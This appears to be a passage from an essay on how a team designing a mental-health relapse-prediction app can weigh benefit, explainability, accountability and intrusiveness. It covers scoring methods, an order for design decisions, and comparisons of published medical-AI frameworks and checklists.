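The weakness of ranking the requirements is that a tiny advantage on the first outweighs any disadvantage on the others. If benefit comes first, automatic treatment wins by one point, even though it scores 3 for accountability and sensing with an alert scores 7. If any other requirement comes first, the questionnaire wins. Sensing with an alert never wins because it is not the best on any requirement, though many people might consider it a sensible compromise.

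### Weighted scores

A weighted score multiplies each requirement by its importance and adds up the results. If only benefit has a special weight, the formula is:

total = (weight × benefit) + explainability + accountability + low intrusiveness

This method has the advantage of using all the scores, so a large gain on one requirement can outweigh a small loss on another. But a high score can also make up for an unacceptably low one. When benefit counts eight times, automatic treatment scores highest because its one-point advantage in benefit over sensing with an alert is worth eight points, more than the six it loses on accountability and intrusiveness together.

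The team can combine these methods. If it requires a score of at least 5 for accountability and then counts benefit eight times, sensing with an alert scores 71 and the questionnaire scores 65. With the same minimum but equal weights, the questionnaire would still score higher.

### Value judgments inside the numbers

In the example, the option that ranks first depends on the weight given to benefit. The questionnaire ranks first if the weight is below 5, sensing with an alert if it is between 5 and 6, and automatic treatment if it is above 6. Better arithmetic can't show which weight is correct, and someone who already had a favourite could pick a weight that put it first. Choosing the weight means deciding how much intrusion a prevented relapse is worth, which is a moral question even when the answer is expressed as a number.

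The choice of columns also affects the ranking. If the team splits low intrusiveness into separate columns for observation, interruption and action, and gives each design the same score in all three, intrusiveness counts three times. Even with benefit counted eight times, the questionnaire then ranks first with 81 points, ahead of sensing with an alert at 79 and automatic treatment at 77.

The choice of scale can also change which design wins. With a weight of 4 on benefit, the questionnaire wins on the original scores with 45 points, against 43 and 41 for the other two designs. If the team stretches each column so that the worst design gets 0 and the best gets 10, automatic treatment wins with 40 points, against 38 for sensing with an alert and 30 for the questionnaire. The designs are the same, but stretching the scale makes a three-point difference in benefit look as large as a six-point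 difference in intrusiveness.

A single score also hides differences between patients. An average of 4 for low intrusiveness may combine ratings for patients who barely notice the app with ratings for patients whose paranoia it worsens.

A design team can reasonably set minimums for the few things that should not be traded for any benefit, and use weights for the rest. The team should publish the range of weights for which its choice scores highest. If that range is as narrow as 5 to 6, the scores provide little support for the choice, and the team needs to defend it with reasons.

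### A sequence of design decisions

A team can use scores to compare designs it has already drawn up. It can also avoid some conflicts by ordering its design decisions so that each one limits what the next has to solve.

#### The action an output triggers

The team should first decide what action the tool's output will lead to, because this determines how much harm a wrong output can do, and so how many false flags the clinic can accept. The action also affects how regulators classify the tool.

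*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a guideline that 117 experts from 50 countries helped to write, likewise recommends defining the tool's intended use and users at the start of the design stage. A team that builds the model first may end up looking for an action that uses it.

#### The least intrusive data that suffice

The team can start with the least intrusive source of data and add others only if they improve the result enough. Suppose 50 of a clinic's patients relapse in a year. In testing, a questionnaire alone gives warning of 20 relapses, adding sleep data raises this to 30, and adding location raises it to 31. Sleep data may be worth the intrusion, but one extra warning, which could be due to chance, is a weak reason to track where every patient goes.

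Collecting less patient data can make a tool harder to check for bias. Lekadir and colleagues point out that a team needs data such as patients' ethnicity to find out whether a model works equally well for everyone, but that holding this data makes patients easier to identify. They recommend informed consent and approval by an ethics committee. The team could also collect such data only from volunteers in a test group, so the finished app would not need it from every patient.

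#### The model and its explanation

Next the team chooses a model that can perform the task with those data. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that clinicians set the accuracy the model must reach. The team can then look for the simplest model that meets this target, so that it doesn't give up interpretability for a gain in accuracy that makes no difference to patients.

Lekadir and colleagues advise asking users whether they need an explanation and, if so, whether it should cover the whole model or individual outputs. They say that software that outlines an organ on a scan, for example, may not need explanations, but they consider them critical for diagnosis.

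If the team does provide explanations, it should test them before any clinician relies on them. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) describes checks that developers can make before clinical evaluation. They can test whether explanations are faithful and stable. They can also alter the model's internal numbers and check that the explanations change, because an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned.

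Bakumenko and colleagues also recommend checking that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match what happens. If the model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of relapse, about 20 of them should relapse. Bakumenko and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. A well-calibrated risk may therefore meet part of the demand for explanations, although it gives no reason for the prediction.

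#### The accountable party

Before launch, the team has to name who will be responsible for each kind of failure and confirm that they accept that responsibility. Lekadir and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility for errors among clinicians, health centres, developers and manufacturers, and arranging compensation and support for patients.

The division of responsibility has to match what each party can control. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues chart who is responsible for each of their requirements. One requirement is that clinicians keep final authority and avoid relying too heavily on the AI. The chart lists the clinician as responsible for this and the developer as only a contributor. This is questionable, because the developer designs the screen that encourages or discourages that reliance.

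If nobody suitable will accept accountability for an automatic change of medicine, the team should go back to the first decision and choose a different action.

#### Stopping the tool and falling back

The team has to decide who can stop the tool and what will replace it. Lekadir and colleagues list several possible responses to a problem, including a warning to users, new input data, a shutdown and a return to human judgment alone. Returning to human judgment works only if the clinic still has staff with the time and skill to take over.

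A tool also needs a plan for when it has too little information. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend that it pass a case to a person when its uncertainty exceeds an agreed limit, and that developers specify in advance what it will do if data are missing. If a patient's phone has been off for two days, the relapse app should report "no data" rather than a low risk score. The clinic could then call the patient.

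Being able to override the software is not enough if the screen discourages it. In *The Imbalanced User-AI Relationships as an Ethical Failure of Front-End Design*, Mwadime (2026) describes a prescribing screen that shows the AI's recommendation in bold with the box already ticked, so a clinician who disagrees has to untick it. Mwadime proposes a visible override button, an expandable "why this recommendation?" panel, and a space where patients can add context. Before anyone changed her treatment, a patient with a newborn could use that space to explain why she was awake at night.

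#### Evidence that would reopen the choice

Before launch, the team should write down what would make it reconsider the design, because it will find failure easier to excuse once it has invested in the product. It might agree to review the design if the app misses more than half of relapses, if a fifth of patients switch it off, or if the questionnaire works just as well. Without the last condition, the team may look for reasons to add data but not to remove it.

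Lekadir and colleagues recommend regular audits, for instance every year, to look for worse performance, new biases and changes in how users make decisions. An audit that starts from alerts will overlook the patients the tool never flagged, whom staff may also have checked less carefully. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) call this reliance on the absence of an alert "AI omission trust". They add that if an X-ray program misses a lung nodule and the radiologist then misses it too, the hospital will record the error as the radiologist's alone.

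This is Karraz and Shahin's hypothesis and still needs testing, but a clinic can guard against the risk with little effort. After every relapse, whether or not the app gave a warning, the clinic can check what the app showed in the weeks before.

### What published frameworks say about clashes

The frameworks by Moreno-Sánchez, Lekadir and Bakumenko cover medical AI in general, while a fourth is specific to mental health. In *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) propose a standard label for AI products, which they developed through a committee of the American Psychiatric Association. The label's eight sections cover matters such as whether the product suits people with serious mental illness, what to do in a crisis, and whether a clinician can override its recommendations. The basic layer is meant to be readable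 by an 11- or 12-year-old, with technical detail available separately.

| Framework | What it gives a team | What it offers when requirements clash |
|---|---|---|
| Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues | Requirements marked must, should or could | A discussion of 12 clashes, with suggestions for each |
| Lekadir and colleagues | 30 recommended practices | A process for weighing the risks and benefits of each measure |
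| Bakumenko and colleagues | Features to build and test before clinical evaluation | Flexibility about methods, with guidance on priorities left to future work |
| Moon and colleagues | Facts to disclose about a product | Information that helps clinicians and patients judge for themselves |

Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues give the most specific advice. When accountability clashes with privacy, they recommend audits that let regulators check a model without seeing patients' data directly, though they admit that such audits may miss biases. When accuracy clashes with transparency, they suggest that accuracy may come first in life-threatening conditions and interpretability in routine diagnosis. This nearly reverses the claim that interpretability matters most in the most dangerous tools. Putting accuracy first makes sense if a black box saves more lives, but a team should establish that it does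 before using the severity of a disease to justify giving up interpretability.

Their advice is not always consistent. To balance accuracy and transparency, they suggest using an interpretable model for the initial decision and a complex one to confirm it. To balance transparency and energy use, they suggest complex models for critical decisions and interpretable ones for routine or confirmatory work. In several of their other suggestions, they end by telling developers, clinicians and regulators to collaborate, which does not help much if those groups have already met and disagree.

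Lekadir and colleagues ask teams to rank risks by their likelihood and consequences, which helps them decide what to tackle first. But they rate 26 of their 30 practices as "highly recommended" for tools that will reach patients, so the ratings barely help a team that cannot carry out all of them. The 26 include deciding whether users need explanations, but not testing whether those explanations are correct or how they affect users. That order is hard to defend, given the evidence that explanations can misrepresent how a tool reached its output and can make clinicians more confident without clearly making them more accurate.

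The frameworks would treat the clinic's three designs differently. The mandatory rule on final decisions would exclude automatic treatment, while Lekadir's process would require the team to assess its risks and provide human oversight. Bakumenko's tests could show that the sensing model was badly calibrated, but not whether tracking patients would be justified if it were well calibrated. Moon's label would show what data each product collects, but the buyer would have to decide whether that was too much.

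### Whether frameworks change designs

The evidence presented for these frameworks is mostly about whether experts find them sensible. Lekadir and colleagues revised their guideline over seven rounds of feedback, and in the final vote fewer than 5% of members disagreed with any recommendation. That is impressive for such a varied group, but the members had helped to write the text, and agreeing with a recommendation is easier than following it. Moreno-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate their requirements with published work on heart disease, which makes them more concrete but doesn't test how they affect a design team.

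Moon and colleagues revised their label after presentations to psychiatrists and an exploratory survey at a webinar. They say it still needs formal validation and input from patients and developers. They also cite a survey experiment which found that information about a device's performance, regulatory approval and oversight could increase people's trust in the device and their intention to use it. The experiment did not test whether having to complete a label leads developers to build safer products.

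Bakumenko and colleagues call for studies that follow several AI projects over time. A more direct test would be to give similar teams the same brief and have half of them use a framework. Clinicians and patients could then judge the designs without knowing which teams had used it. The test should also measure how much work the framework requires, since Bakumenko and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may struggle to follow all of the paper's recommendations.

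### Do checklists hide trade-offs?

Critics object that a checklist lets a team meet each requirement on paper without acknowledging what it sacrificed to do so. The team might tick both "keeps a full record" and "protects privacy" even though it keeps that record by storing a year of patients' locations. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* reports extensive criticism of AI ethics based on general principles, and cites a review which concluded that guidelines need accompanying ethical analysis and practical strategies.

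Some of the frameworks' creators share the concern. Bakumenko and colleagues argue that a rigid checklist would either exclude good alternatives or be too general to help. Moon and colleagues warn that their label could lead to superficial compliance. The label is also voluntary, so a company with something to hide can decline to fill it in. Mwadime adds that a product can satisfy formal transparency rules even if its users cannot question or influence what it does.

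Still, a checklist helps a team remember things it would otherwise forget. A team that has argued for weeks about which model to use may never have discussed what happens when a patient's phone runs out of battery. An outsider can also check a list much more easily than a team's general assurance that it has thought about ethics. Alternatives such as a weighted total hide trade-offs at least as much as a checklist does.

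This reply is convincing for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a named person can switch the tool off at night, but weaker for matters of degree, such as whether privacy protection is "adequate". For those, a team can record what it gave up, who is worse off and which alternative it rejected. The clinic might write that it chose sensing over the questionnaire because it expected to catch ten more relapses a year, that this meant recording the sleep of 400 patients, and that it dropped location tracking after patients objected. A patient or regulator could challenge the choice more easily from that entry than from a tick.
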